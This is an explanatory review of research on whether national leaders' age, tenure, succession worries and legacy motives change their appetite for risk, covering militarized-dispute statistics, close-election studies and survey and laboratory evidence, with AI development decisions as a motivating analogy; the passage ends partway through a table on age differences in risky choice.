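# Leader age, succession and legacy motives in high-stakes technology decisions

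## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers who study leader age and risk ask whether a leader's age, health, doubt about who will succeed them, or wish to be remembered changes how much risk they accept on their country's behalf. Political scientists have mainly studied war, because records of armed conflicts between states go back two centuries. Psychologists have run experiments on ageing and on reminders of death, and historians and physicians have studied the papers of leaders who fell ill in office.

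The question now also applies to advanced AI. A government that backs AI development has to decide how fast to go, how much testing to require and how far to believe a rival's promise to slow down. Some companies openly aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, and a mistake with such a system might be irreversible. If a handful of people make the final decisions, and if nearness to death or a wish for glory influences them, their private circumstances matter to everyone who outlives them. There is little direct evidence on this. Most of what researchers know concerns war and applies to AI only by analogy. The analogy is weak in places because harm from a badly tested AI system might appear years later, while a border clash has consequences within days, and because company executives make many AI decisions before any head of government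 hears of them.

### How old the leaders are

Pew Research Center's *As Trump turns 80, who are the oldest* (2026) covers the leaders of 186 of the 193 United Nations member states. Their median age was 63 on 14 June 2026, the day Donald Trump turned 80. The largest group, 62 leaders, were in their sixties. Thirty-eight were under 50, and 51, a little over a quarter, were 70 or older. Only 16 were older than Trump. The oldest was Paul Biya of Cameroon, at 93, and the youngest was Balendra Shah of Nepal, at 36.

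Counting by country understates how many people live under old leaders. Ritchie (2026), in *One in ten people are older than 65*, compiled ages for more than 140 countries and found that two in three people live under a leader older than 70. The most populous countries account for the difference. According to an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima, only one of the ten most populous countries, India, had a leader of 70 or older in early 2014, and eight did a decade later. Based on Pew's ages, the count was also eight in June 2026. Part of the rise came from leaders who stayed in office, such as Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, who were in their early sixties in 2014.

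The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, belong to this group. The table gives Pew Research Center's figures for the ages of leaders in these two countries, the other nuclear-armed states and the three Gulf monarchies with the largest AI ambitions.

| Country | Leader | Age on 14 June 2026 | Nuclear-armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | King Salman | 90 | No |
| United States | Donald Trump | 80 | Yes |
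| Israel | Benjamin Netanyahu | 76 | Yes |
| India | Narendra Modi | 75 | Yes |
| Pakistan | Shehbaz Sharif | 74 | Yes |
| Russia | Vladimir Putin | 73 | Yes |
| China | Xi Jinping | 72 (73 the next day) | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Mohamed bin Zayed | 65 | No |
| United Kingdom | Keir Starmer | 63 | Yes |
| France | Emmanuel Macron | 48 | Yes |
| Qatar | Tamim bin Hamad | 46 | No |
| North Korea | Kim Jong-un | 44 | Yes |

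Six of the nine nuclear-armed states thus had a leader aged 72 or over. In Britain, Andy Burnham, who is 56, later replaced Starmer on 20 July, according to *Historisches Treffen* in the German newspaper Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger. In Israel, Gadi Eisenkot had signed coalition agreements by early December 2026 and was preparing to replace Netanyahu, then 77, according to CNA's *Eisenkot vows to be Israel PM soon after coalition deals, Trump call*.

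The Saudi row needs a decision about who counts as the leader, as well as an update. King Salman is head of state and formally the ruler, but his son, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, runs the government, and he was 40 on the date of Pew's count. Ritchie lists whoever holds the main executive power, and so lists the son. Any statistical study that includes Saudi Arabia has to make the same decision, which determines whether the country has the second-oldest leader in the world or one of the younger ones. The Saudi case does not represent the whole Gulf. Qatar's emir is in his forties, but the president of the Emirates is 65 and the emir of Kuwait is 85.

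### Kinds of rule, and what counts as a dispute

A leader's age can affect policy only to the extent that the leader does, so the type of regime matters. In a personalist regime, one ruler controls appointments and policy, and no party, army or constitution constrains him. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) counts a regime as personalist if neither the leader's party, if he has one, nor the security apparatus exerts independent control. Libya under Muammar Qaddafi is a clear example. Most cases are less clear, and Escribà-Folch and Timoneda treat personalism as a matter of degree, which varies between autocracies and can change within one over time. For example, a dictator who at first answers to a committee may later choose its members. This complicates the study of age, because rulers often gain power as they grow older.

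Dynastic regimes pass power within a family, whether or not the country is formally a monarchy. Togo is a republic, but the Gnassingbé family has governed it for 60 years. GZERO Media's *Africa’s age gap* reports that in 2025 Faure Gnassingbé rewrote the constitution and took a new post, president of the council of ministers, which has no term limit. A regime can be both dynastic and personalist, because "dynastic" describes who succeeds the leader, while "personalist" describes who can block the current leader's decisions.

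Under institutionalized rule, parties, legislatures or established procedures constrain the leader and can replace him. In Britain in June 2026, for example, Starmer conceded that he had lost the support of his party's members of Parliament and would leave once the party had chosen a successor, as ABC News' *How Keir Starmer will be replaced as UK prime minister* (2026) explains. Burnham took office the following month, after a contest that followed published rules. A leader's age probably affects foreign policy less in such a state than it did in Qaddafi's Libya, since colleagues can restrain or remove a prime minister whose judgement worries them.

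Most of the statistical work tries to explain militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. These range from a naval manoeuvre meant as a warning to a full invasion. Most fall far short of war, for which scholars usually require at least a thousand battle deaths. One example is the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when India struck targets in Pakistan and in Pakistani-administered Kashmir after a terrorist attack on tourists. Pakistan retaliated, and the fighting stopped within days.

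Researchers usually use dispute initiation as a rough proxy for a leader's appetite for risk, and they record the state that first threatens or uses force as the initiator. On the ordinary reading of this rule, India initiated the 2025 clash, but its government saw the strikes as retaliation, and a different leader might have judged that doing nothing was more dangerous. Initiation also doesn't capture the risks a leader takes by neglect. This is a serious gap in studying AI decisions, where the dangerous choice may be to skip a safeguard.

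### Five routes from age to risk

If older leaders do behave differently from younger ones, at least five mechanisms could explain the difference, and several of them would make older leaders more cautious.

A person's taste for risk may itself change with age. If people mellow as they get older, as is commonly believed, a leader would like a gamble less at 75 than he did at 45, even with the same odds and stakes. But that belief is about ordinary people, and national leaders are not typical. A leader who rose to power through a series of successful gambles may have concluded that taking risks works.

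A leader's time horizon is how far ahead he expects to live or rule, and so to enjoy or suffer the results of a choice. It changes what he stands to gain or lose without changing his tastes. For example, a leader who expects to live ten more years might consider a programme that will bring prestige in two years but carries a one-in-ten chance of disaster in twenty. If he cares only about what he will live to see, he will go ahead, because he expects to enjoy the prestige and die before any disaster. If the programme instead brought heavy losses at once and benefits in twenty years, he would refuse it. Most discussions of old men in a hurry mention only that a short horizon favours gambles whose losses come late, but it also discourages gambles whose rewards come late.

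A leader's horizon in office can also differ from his horizon in life. A president with a fixed term must leave when it ends, whatever his health. A dictator who expects a coup next month has a shorter horizon in office than a healthy prime minister twice his age.

Illness and cognitive decline affect the quality of leaders' decisions more than their willingness to take risks. According to *Лудостта на лидерите* ("The Madness of the Leaders"), a 2026 article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, abilities such as processing speed, working memory and solving unfamiliar problems fade early, while vocabulary and accumulated knowledge last longer. Differences between individuals are greatest after 70, according to the same article. An impaired leader might misread a warning and escalate, or he might hesitate, put off a decision and leave matters to aides with their own aims. Mistakes should therefore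 become more common in both directions, so an average across many leaders could show no change even if the errors were grave. Decisions about a new technology would rely on the abilities that fade first, whereas experience would help more in a crisis with an old enemy.

Legacy motives are wishes to have an effect or a reputation that outlasts one's life or time in office. They counteract the short horizon, because a leader who cares how history will judge him has a reason to care about events after his death. This can make him careful, especially if he already has a secure reputation to protect. It can also make him reckless if he has yet to secure the achievement he wants and it must come while he can still receive the credit. He might then press a territorial claim or race to build a machine that nobody has built before. The direction depends on what he thinks he has already achieved, which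 data on leaders' ages don't capture.

An unsettled succession differs from all of these because other people start to prepare for the ruler's absence as he ages, even if his own mind does not change. GZERO Media notes that intense and sometimes violent succession battles often break out, frequently within presidential families, when entrenched leaders near the end. The ruler might pick a foreign quarrel to rally supporters, an heir might seek one to prove himself, or a hostile neighbour might see a chance to attack. But a ruler who suspects his generals may keep the army at home, because he wants loyal troops near the palace and no victorious commander returning from the front.

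These accounts imply different patterns of behaviour. If a short time horizon explains the effect of age, a leader of 50 with a fatal cancer should act more like one of 85 than like healthy leaders his own age. If succession explains it, the effect should be smaller in countries where the constitution or ruling party settles who comes next. If preferences change with age, the change should also appear in ordinary people, since it does not depend on holding power. Several mechanisms may also operate in the same leader and cancel out, so finding no average effect of age does not show that age is harmless in every leader.

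### What travels with age

Older leaders differ from younger ones in more than age, and the difference that most complicates comparison is tenure, the number of years in office. Samhan (2026), in *Trump cumple 80 años*, reports the political scientist Magni-Berton's point that many of the oldest rulers took power young and aged in office, while democracies tend to select candidates who are already old. Biya was not yet 50 when he became president. Putin has spent 27 years in office by Ritchie's count, which includes his time as prime minister. None of the 25 liberal democracies in her data has a leader who has served more than ten years. Long tenure could matter regardless of age, because a ruler of three decades has usually outlasted or dismissed the advisers who contradicted him. A leader can also have long tenure while still young, as Kim Jong-un, in power since 2011, does.

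Older leaders are also a selected group, because leaders who gamble badly tend to lose their posts. Those still in office in old age are disproportionately careful or lucky, so their record may be a poor guide to how ageing would have affected the rest.

Generation is even harder to separate from age. Putin, Xi and Modi were all born between 1950 and 1953, so anything they have in common might come from growing up in the Cold War. A leader's birth year equals the calendar year minus his age. Any two of these determine the third, so no amount of data can separate their linear effects without a further assumption. Researchers also use age as a proxy for health because living rulers' medical records are usually secret, but it is a poor one, since health varies so much among people over 70.

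Leader age is also correlated with regime type. Seven of the ten oldest leaders in Pew's list govern countries that Freedom House rates as "not free". The Actualno article puts the average leader's age in 2024 at 68 in such countries, 62 in those rated partly free and 60 in free ones. Anything that autocracies do more often than democracies will therefore look like a tendency of older leaders.

An invented example shows how large the illusion can be. Of 200 leaders, 100 run personalist regimes and 100 run institutionalized ones. In any given year, a personalist leader has a 20 percent chance of starting a dispute and an institutionalized leader has a 5 percent chance. Age does not affect these chances, but 80 of the personalist leaders are 70 or older, compared with 20 of the institutionalized leaders.

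| | Leaders aged 70 or over | Younger leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Personalist regimes | 80 leaders, 16 disputes | 20 leaders, 4 disputes |
| Institutionalized regimes | 20 leaders, 1 dispute | 80 leaders, 4 disputes |
| Both together | 100 leaders, 17 disputes | 100 leaders, 8 disputes |

Someone who read only the bottom row would conclude that old leaders are twice as dangerous as young ones. Regime type is a confounder because it influences both how old the leader is and how many disputes he starts. Confounding can even hide an effect in the opposite direction. Suppose age did calm personalist rulers, so that the older ones started disputes at a rate of 15 percent instead of 20. They would then start 12 disputes, old leaders as a whole would start 13, and the bottom row would still make old leaders look more belligerent than young ones.

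Comparing personalist rulers only with other personalist rulers removes this error. Another remedy is to follow each leader through his career, which holds constant his generation and, in most cases, his type of regime. But that method cannot separate age from tenure, because both go up by one every year. To separate them, a researcher has to compare leaders who took office at different ages, say 50 and 70, after the same number of years in power. If Magni-Berton is right, many of the late starters come from democracies and many of the early ones from autocracies, so the researcher has to account for regime type again.

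## Statistical studies of leader age and armed disputes

The two main statistical studies of leader age and armed conflict reached opposite conclusions. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (Horowitz, McDermott and Stam, 2005) found that leaders in general become more likely to start and escalate militarized disputes as they get older. *Leader age and international conflict* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2023) found that democracies were much less likely to engage in military conflict when an older candidate had narrowly beaten a younger one. The 2005 study covers dictators as well as democrats, but something other than age may have made the older leaders' countries more warlike. The 2023 study handles that problem better by looking at close elections, but it leaves out dictators.

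### Age and regime type, 1875 to 2002

Horowitz and colleagues examined more than 100,000 interstate dyads, or pairs of states, between 1875 and 2002 to see whether one state in each pair started a dispute with the other. Working with pairs lets researchers account for some states having had more occasions to fight each other, as France and Germany have compared with Bolivia and Nepal. It also makes the sample look larger than it is for a study of age. A leader whose state appears in 50 pairs contributes 50 rows of data about the same leader, so the amount of evidence on age depends on the number of leaders, not the number of rows.

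Across all regimes, older leaders were more likely to initiate disputes and to escalate them. But leaders rarely start a dispute with any particular state, so even a large relative effect is small in absolute terms. In a hypothetical case, if a 50-year-old leader had a 4 in 1,000 chance of starting a dispute with a given neighbour in a year, and the chance were 50% higher for a 75-year-old, the older leader's chance would still be only 6 in 1,000.

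The study also asked whether age has the same effect under every kind of regime. Statisticians test this with an interaction term, an extra variable that multiplies two others together. In simplified form, such a model looks like this:

log-odds of initiating a dispute = a + b × age + c × personalist + d × (age × personalist)

"Personalist" equals 1 for a personalist regime and 0 for any other, and log-odds are a rescaled version of probability. Each extra year of age adds b + d to the log-odds for a personalist ruler but only b for other leaders, because the last two terms are zero for them. If b is 0.02 and d is −0.03, personalist rulers become less likely to start disputes as they age, while other leaders become more likely to. If d is only −0.01, personalist rulers also become more likely to start disputes with age, but their log-odds rise half as fast as those of other leaders.

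The interaction is negative in both cases. In 2005, Horowitz and colleagues wrote that the general effect reverses in personalist regimes, which corresponds to a d large enough to outweigh b. But they also described the reversal as a decline in relative risk "in comparison to other types of regimes", which would be true even with the smaller d. The cautious reading is that ageing adds less risk under a personalist ruler than elsewhere, and may reduce it. Age raised the risk of initiation more in democracies than in personalist regimes, and most in intermediate regimes, which are neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic. On these figures, ageing leaders in intermediate regimes are a greater concern than ageing personalist rulers.

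### Separating age from tenure and experience

Later studies addressed the fact that older leaders have often held office for longer. Potter studied American presidents in *Does Experience Matter?* (2007), and Bak and Palmer studied leaders' tenure and age in *Testing the Biden Hypotheses* (2010). *The General Age of Leadership* (Spisak 2012) cites both, along with the 2005 study, as evidence that leaders in industrialized societies start more disputes as they age and also become targets more often. But Potter found that US involvement in international crises declines the longer a president serves. If both results hold, the riskiest American president is an old one who has just taken office, and over two terms the effects of age and experience work in opposite directions.

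The finding about targets means that some disputes in an old leader's record began because someone else decided to test him. In *More than a Number*, Byun and Carson (2023) argue that existing research pays too much attention to age in years. Foreign leaders judge a counterpart's age when they meet him, and they view him harshly if he shows signs of senility. They could therefore treat two 78-year-old presidents very differently, and a dataset that records only birth dates would not show the difference.

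In autocracies, longer tenure appears to increase the risk of conflict. *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) used dispute records for 178 nations between 1840 and 2014. New democratic and autocratic leaders had similarly low chances of getting into a dispute. As leaders spent more time in office, the chance fell slightly for democratic leaders and rose for autocrats, most clearly for disputes the autocrats initiated.

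Their explanation is a formal model in which a leader depends on a winning coalition, the group whose backing keeps her in office. Over time she learns which members she does not like or trust, and replaces them. Those who remain become more confident of keeping their privileges, and therefore more loyal. The privileges are worth most when the coalition is small, as in an autocracy, because few people share them. An established autocrat can therefore lose a war and stay in power, as Saddam Hussein did after his defeat in Kuwait, whereas Anthony Eden resigned as British prime minister after the 1956 Suez crisis. The model also implies that established autocrats put less money and effort into the disputes they enter, because the same money buys more loyalty at home.

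Age plays no part in this model. A ruler of 45 and a ruler of 75 would behave alike if each had been in power for fifteen years. The tenure result also seems to contradict the 2005 result, because long-serving personalist rulers are usually old. The two can both be right if autocrats become bolder the longer they rule but more cautious as they age. In later work summarized by Valenzuela Correa and Smith, Bak divided autocrats' rule into an early power struggle, consolidation and decline, and argued that conflict is most likely during consolidation. This could also explain both results, since an autocrat who took power at 40 might be most aggressive at 55 and much less so at 75.

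In *Why Leaders Fight*, Horowitz, Stam and Ellis moved from age to what leaders had done before they took office, and compiled a dataset of leaders' backgrounds. *Rebel Leader Age and the Outcomes of Civil Wars* (Silverman, Acosta and Huang, 2023) cites the book for a warning about heads of state who served in the armed forces without seeing combat. Such experiences depend on birth year, which again makes it hard to separate the effects of generation from those of age. A man who was 20 in 1943 was far more likely to see combat than one who was 20 in 1963.

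### Close elections as a natural experiment

Bertoli and colleagues mention several of history's many rash young leaders. One is the Austrian emperor Franz Joseph, who at 23 broke with Russia during the Crimean War, against the advice of the 80-year-old Metternich. They say this led to the rivalry in the Balkans that drew him into the First World War. But he was 83 when he entered that war, so his life could also be used as an example of the danger of old rulers.

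Their statistical method, regression discontinuity, avoids this problem by using elections so close that chance could have decided the winner. The researcher finds elections for national leader in which the two candidates differed greatly in age, then records the older candidate's margin, which is positive for a win and negative for a loss. Elections with margins far from zero are of little use, because a landslide for the older candidate might reflect public alarm about a hostile neighbour. When the margin is near zero, bad weather in one province could have changed the winner. Countries where the older candidate barely won should therefore resemble countries where he barely lost, including in the threats they faced. If the two groups later fight at different rates, the election result is the most likely reason.

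Countries that narrowly chose the older candidate were much less likely to engage in military conflict. The estimated effect was larger in more consolidated democracies and in presidential democracies where the president's party also controlled the legislature. Bertoli and colleagues suggest that leaders in these conditions have more influence over foreign policy or feel more secure in office. The pattern supports their view that leaders themselves affect whether countries enter conflicts, because a leader's age should matter most where the leader has the most freedom to act. The researchers report that their sample is fairly representative of democracies.

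The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Countries elect national leaders only once every few years, and few of these elections are both very close and between candidates of very different ages. With so few cases, one or two wars can change the estimate greatly, and dividing the sample into subgroups leaves even fewer cases to compare.

Local politics provides larger samples. Alesina, Troiano and Cassidy (2015), in *Old and Young Politicians*, applied the same design to more than 20,000 mayoral terms in Italy between 1993 and 2010. They found no sign that older or younger candidates could manipulate close results, which would have made narrow wins unusually common for one group. The estimated jump in the number of elections at a winning margin of zero was −0.001, with a standard error of 0.033. Towns where the older candidate narrowly won also did not differ significantly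 from towns where the younger one did on any of twelve characteristics. The design is weaker at isolating the effect of age, because the mayors differed in other ways too. The older winners were eight years older on average, but they also had a year more political experience and half a year less schooling, and they were 2 percentage points less likely to be women and 8 points more likely to have been born in the town.

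A narrow election thus randomizes the choice between two people, who also differ in traits other than age. Marshall (2022), in *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?*, proves that these other differences can be systematic, in which case a larger sample does not remove them. If voters dislike a trait, a candidate who has it and still ties must have something else that they like. For example, if voters mark a candidate down for being 76 and he still ties with a rival of 50, he is probably unusually reassuring, experienced or well known. The estimate then combines the effect of being old with the effects of those qualities.

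In a 2024 post with the same title, Marshall distinguishes the effect of a trait with all the politician's other traits held constant from the effect of the trait together with everything that comes with it. *Seeing Like a District*, a paper on the same designs, reaches the compatible conclusion that these designs can show what happens to a place that elects one type of leader over another in a close race. The combined effect is enough for a voter who wants to know whether the older candidate is the safer choice. But it does not establish that ageing calms a leader, and an old dictator may have none of the qualities that allowed an old democrat to win.

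A leader's party is another possible complication. *Is There a War Party?* (2019), by the same three researchers, Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, used close presidential elections to compare parties. Countries became much more likely to initiate disputes after a candidate from a challenger party won, particularly in the new leader's first year. If younger candidates come more often from challenger parties, some of the apparent effect of youth may come from the change of party. The study also found that electing right-wing candidates increased aggression. If older candidates lean further to the right, this would instead hide part of the calming effect of age.

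### Do worried voters choose older leaders?

Bertoli and colleagues suggest why earlier research might have got the direction of the effect wrong. Voters in democracies might favour older leaders when they expect trouble abroad. Older leaders would then preside over more conflicts because they took office in more dangerous times.

A modest preference for older candidates in dangerous times would be enough to hide or reverse the effect of age. Suppose an older candidate runs against a younger one in 100 elections in dangerous times and 100 in calm times. A young leader has a 20 percent chance of a dispute in dangerous times and a 5 percent chance in calm ones, and an old leader's chances are a quarter lower in both. If the older candidate wins 62 of the dangerous elections and 38 of the calm ones, the 100 old leaders and the 100 young leaders each have about 10.7 disputes, and age seems to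 make no difference. If the older candidate wins 70 and 30, the old leaders have about 11.6 disputes and the young ones 9.5. A researcher who could not measure the danger would then conclude that old leaders cause conflict, even though each was less likely to have a dispute than the younger rival would have been in office.

Spisak ran two online experiments that bear on whether people choose this way. In one, 145 volunteers with an average age of 23 saw pairs of computer-made faces, some older and some younger, and voted for a president. They preferred the older faces when the accompanying story described a nation at war and the younger faces when it described peace. For the other, in August 2008, he blended photographs of Barack Obama and John McCain into old and young faces to make an older and a younger version of each. Another 224 volunteers chose the older face for wartime, whichever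 candidate it resembled, and again tended to prefer the younger one for peacetime. The switch matters because a general respect for experience would have favoured the older face in peacetime too.

These results make the explanation plausible, but they come from young volunteers who knew nothing about the candidates' parties or records. Real voters know much more, and in November 2008, with American troops fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, they elected Obama, who was about 25 years younger than McCain. Spisak suggests that McCain would have had a better chance if he had made the threat of conflict the main issue. The face experiments also did not measure how older leaders behave in office, so they fit two different accounts. Spisak took it as established that older leaders get into more disputes, and argued that followers sense this and choose them for their dominance. In the account of Bertoli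 and colleagues, voters may also choose older leaders when conflict threatens, but those leaders turn out to be less aggressive.

The explanation also fits the 2005 results imperfectly. If voters' fears produced the association between age and disputes, it should be strongest in full democracies, where voters have the most say, but Horowitz and colleagues found it strongest in intermediate regimes. Party elites or generals might also prefer an older man in a crisis, but a ruler who took power at 45 can still be in office at 75 without anyone having to choose him again. Selection by worried publics probably explains some of the disagreement between the studies, and differences in tenure probably explain some of the rest. The older leaders in the 2005 data include many who had ruled for decades, while the close-election design compares people who have just won an election.

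### Why election evidence stops short of autocrats

Close elections are informative only if nobody can decide the result in advance. A dictator who can add votes will add enough to win, so his narrow victories reflect fraud rather than chance. Many autocrats never face a rival, and where a family or ruling party picks the successor, there is no vote margin to measure. Deaths in office are a partial substitute because their timing can be close to random, but a ruler's death changes the leader's other traits as well as their age, and it sets off a succession.

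The pattern within democracies, where age appears to calm leaders more as they gain power and security, may not hold for autocrats. An elected president with a friendly legislature still expects to answer to voters or to leave on a known date, and he has not spent thirty years removing people who disagree with him. Extending the pattern would also conflict with the tenure finding, in which security frees autocrats to start disputes. The 2005 result for personalist regimes does fit the extension, which implies that the calming effect might be greatest in a secure autocrat whom nobody can restrain.

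### Rebel commanders and Italian mayors

Rebel leaders, like autocrats, usually have more personal discretion than elected heads of government. Silverman and colleagues assembled biographies of 425 top rebel leaders, all but one of them men, from civil wars between 1980 and 2011. They predicted that young leaders would be rash and lose, middle-aged ones would have the steadiness and ambition to win, and elderly ones would settle because they had little time left and wanted to leave a legacy. The table shows the share of years under leaders of each age group that ended in each outcome. Most years ended with the war still going on.

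| Outcome | Leader 35 or under | Leader 36 to 64 | Leader 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace agreement | 1.64% | 3.72% | 5.44% |
| Government victory | 3.69% | 1.71% | 2.36% |
| Rebel victory | 1.64% | 1.86% | 0.71% |

The rise in peace agreements fits the theory. Young and middle-aged leaders differ very little in their rate of victory. A regression with both age and age squared, which allows an effect to rise and later fall, put the chance of agreement above 20 percent a year for the oldest leaders and the chance of defeat above 40 percent for the youngest. These estimates are far from the raw averages and depend on how the curve behaves at its ends, where there are few leaders. Rebel victories are also scarce. They ended 1.5 percent of all leadership-years, which would be only about 17 of the 1,116 observations in the main model.

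The age pattern held after controlling for years in charge, which helps separate age from tenure. It also held after controlling for the length of the war and whether the leader had started it. The study's main example of an elderly peacemaker is Yasser Arafat, who signed the first Oslo agreement with Israel at 64, a year after he survived a plane crash in the Libyan desert. Associates said the crash had reminded him of his mortality. Silverman and colleagues acknowledge that he had also lost Soviet support and had backed Saddam Hussein in the Gulf War, so he had reasons to negotiate at any age. Rebels are usually the weaker side, and a settlement may be the only achievement within their reach, whereas an old ruler with a strong army has other options.

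The Italian study covers local government finances rather than violence, but it separates two of the ways age could affect behaviour. Alesina and colleagues found no evidence that older and younger mayors differed in average spending or revenue over a term, but younger mayors raised investment more as an election approached and funded it with larger transfers from higher levels of government. For each additional year of a mayor's age, capital spending rose by roughly 9 euros less per resident over the term, against an average increase of about 110 euros. Each year also lowered the chance of re-election by about 1 percentage point.

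The researchers conclude that career concerns explain the pattern best, since a mayor of 40 has more elections ahead than one of 65. Younger mayors would have attracted more money every year if they were simply more energetic, and would have invested more throughout the term if they cared more about the distant future because they expected to live longer. The finding held in an additional check that assumed unmeasured differences between the mayors at the threshold were as large as the measured ones.

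### What the numbers imply for a 75-year-old autocrat

The statistics give very little basis for predicting what a particular 75-year-old autocrat will do. The 2005 study suggests that age adds less risk under personalist rulers than in other regimes, and may even reduce it. Rebel leaders over 65 settled more often. Evidence from close elections also points towards lower risk with age, but it comes from democracies. However, autocrats start more disputes the longer they rule, and most 75-year-old autocrats have ruled for a long time.

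Knowing when an autocrat took power may therefore help more than knowing his age. A 75-year-old who seized power at 45 has had thirty years to fill his coalition with loyal people and, according to Valenzuela Correa and Smith, can stay in power after a failed war. A 75-year-old who took over at 72 cannot yet be sure of his supporters. The longer-serving leader may be more dangerous, even if both are calmer than they were at 40.

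*Alternation through Death* (2018), a study of 160 countries from 1960 to 2008, found that violent rebellion becomes less likely as a dictator gets older, while a democratic leader's age has no such effect. The explanation is that opponents of an old dictator can wait for him to die. A ruler who faces fewer rebels has less need for a foreign dispute to rally support, but he can also spare more troops for one, so foreign disputes could become either more or less likely.

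None of these studies measured decisions about AI. In the Italian investment data, which come closest to a choice about technology, age changed when politicians spent but had little effect on the average amount. The timing followed the electoral calendar, which does not constrain a 75-year-old autocrat.

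## Experiments and surveys on ageing, reminders of death and risk

The statistics on leaders and disputes do not show whether a person's willingness to take risks changes with age. Researchers can test this more directly on ordinary people, because they can follow the same people for years or offer the same gamble to people of 25 and 75. In surveys, people describe themselves as less willing to take risks as they get older. In laboratory tasks, older and younger adults often accept similar risks, but older adults do worse when they have to learn the odds for themselves. Experiments seemed to show that reminders of death make people more hostile to outsiders, but a large attempt to repeat a classic result failed.

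### How researchers measure a taste for risk

In a typical lottery experiment, people choose between $100 for certain and an even chance of winning $200 or nothing. The gamble's expected value, or average payout over many plays, is 0.5 × $200 + 0.5 × $0 = $100, the same as the certain option. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* explains that people tend to prefer the certain option when they stand to gain. Economists call this risk aversion. To measure its strength, the researcher lowers the certain amount until the person prefers to gamble. Someone who switches at $50 gives up $50 on average to avoid the uncertainty, which shows stronger risk aversion than switching at $70 and giving up $30.

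Economists often model risk aversion by assuming that each extra dollar is worth a little less to a person than the one before. If someone values a sum of money at its square root, a 50% chance of $200 is worth 0.5 × √200, or about 7.07, the same as a certain $50. That person would take any certain sum above $50 over the gamble. Many people reverse this preference for losses and would rather take a 50% chance of losing $200 than a certain loss of $100. At any age, a leader's choice may therefore depend on whether he thinks he is protecting a gain or escaping a loss.

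Surveys instead ask people how willing they are to take risks, or how often they do something risky, such as drinking or smoking. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 358 measures, both questions like these and tasks such as lotteries, using data on 579,114 people from 33 long-running panels. The average correlation between measures was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, which suggests that they don't all measure the same trait. Answers to different questions about willingness correlated fairly well, at 0.41, but correlations between different types of measure, such as a lottery and a question about willingness, were about 0.1 or lower.

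Differences in reliability explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how well the measures agreed, even though people's results in lotteries and similar tasks change a lot from one session to the next. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that the measures agree poorly because they capture different things. For example, how often someone drives dangerously depends partly on whether they own a car, and choices between lotteries depend partly on skill with numbers.

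People's willingness to take risks also varies between areas of their lives. *HEXACO Personality Traits and Risky Choices in Hypothetical Financial Lotteries* describes research in which extreme-sports enthusiasts took more recreational risks than other people, but not notably more risks with their health or money. In *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026) found that people's answers to a general question about their willingness to take risks did not predict well how often they took them. A president who is careful with his savings could therefore still take military risks.

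### Willingness to take risks falls with age in surveys

*Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2015) provides the most detailed evidence on age. It uses two surveys that question many of the same people year after year. The Dutch survey asked people to agree or disagree with six statements about investment, including one about borrowing money to make a profitable investment. The German survey asked people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. After exclusions, there were 35,173 Dutch observations from 1993 to 2011 and 120,837 German ones from 2004 to 2011.

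The researchers first had to separate the effects of age from those of generation and calendar year, a problem that also affects comparisons of leaders. They assumed that the calendar year matters mainly because people feel bolder when the economy is doing well, so they replaced it with economic growth, which rises and falls rather than increasing steadily. With this substitution, willingness to take risks fell by about 0.023 standard deviations per year of age, and more slowly after about 65. The decline over ten years was roughly half the gap between men and women. It also appeared when the researchers looked only at changes within the same person, although it was smaller in the Dutch data.

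Over thirty years, the full rate would add up to about 0.7 standard deviations. That is a large difference between groups but a poor predictor of how any individual will answer. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random member of a group that is more cautious by this amount will be bolder than a random member of the other group about three times in ten.

Dohmen and colleagues also examined whether people take fewer risks with age because their taste for risk changes or because their time horizon shortens. They used answers from a related German survey about how often people considered the future one, five and ten years ahead when they made decisions. Controlling for these answers left the age pattern almost unchanged, which suggests that people don't become more cautious just because they plan less far ahead. But more than 70 percent of the people in the two main panels were under 60,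 and most could expect decades more of life, so the result is weak evidence about a ruler of 80 who may not live to see the outcome of his decision.

*Propensity for Risk Taking* (Mata, Josef and Hertwig, 2016) looked for the same pattern among 147,118 people aged 15 to 99 in 77 countries. Respondents rated how much they resembled someone who valued adventure, risk and an exciting life. The ratings fell with age in the vast majority of countries, but much less in some than in others. The table shows the results for the seven nuclear-armed states in the sample, adjusted for sex, education, family and employment. A more negative figure means a steeper decline. The figures can be compared between countries, but they are not yearly changes.

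| Country | Respondents | Age coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,163 | −2.21 |
| France | 993 | −1.88 |
| China | 3,872 | −1.79 |
| Britain | 1,006 | −1.61 |
| Russia | 3,640 | −1.27 |
| India | 2,759 | −0.30 |
| Pakistan | 1,176 | −0.23 |

The decline was flatter in countries with more hardship, which the researchers measured with six indicators, including infant mortality, murder rates and income inequality. The correlation between hardship and the age coefficient was 0.56. They attribute this to people having to keep competing for resources throughout their lives in harsh conditions. This would not make an old Indian or Pakistani leader bolder than an old American one, because heads of government don't live in those conditions.

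Each respondent also answered only once, so this study cannot separate age from generation, whereas the Dutch and German panels can. The question combines risk with excitement, so it could miss a man of 75 who has lost all interest in adventure but is still willing to invade a neighbouring country.

### Why older people look reckless in some tasks and timid in others

Results from laboratory studies are less consistent. *Age differences in risky choice* (Mata, Josef and colleagues, 2011) combined 29 comparisons of younger adults (mostly aged 18 to 35) and older adults (mostly aged 65 to 85), covering 4,093 people in total. The table gives the average difference in each task, in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning that older adults took more risk.

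| Task | What the participant does | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa Gambling Task | Draws from four decks of cards and learns which ones pay | +0.28 |
| Investment task | Chooses between two stocks and a safe bond, and learns which stock is better | +0.46 |
| Balloon task | Earns money for each pump, but loses it if the balloon bursts | −0.38 |
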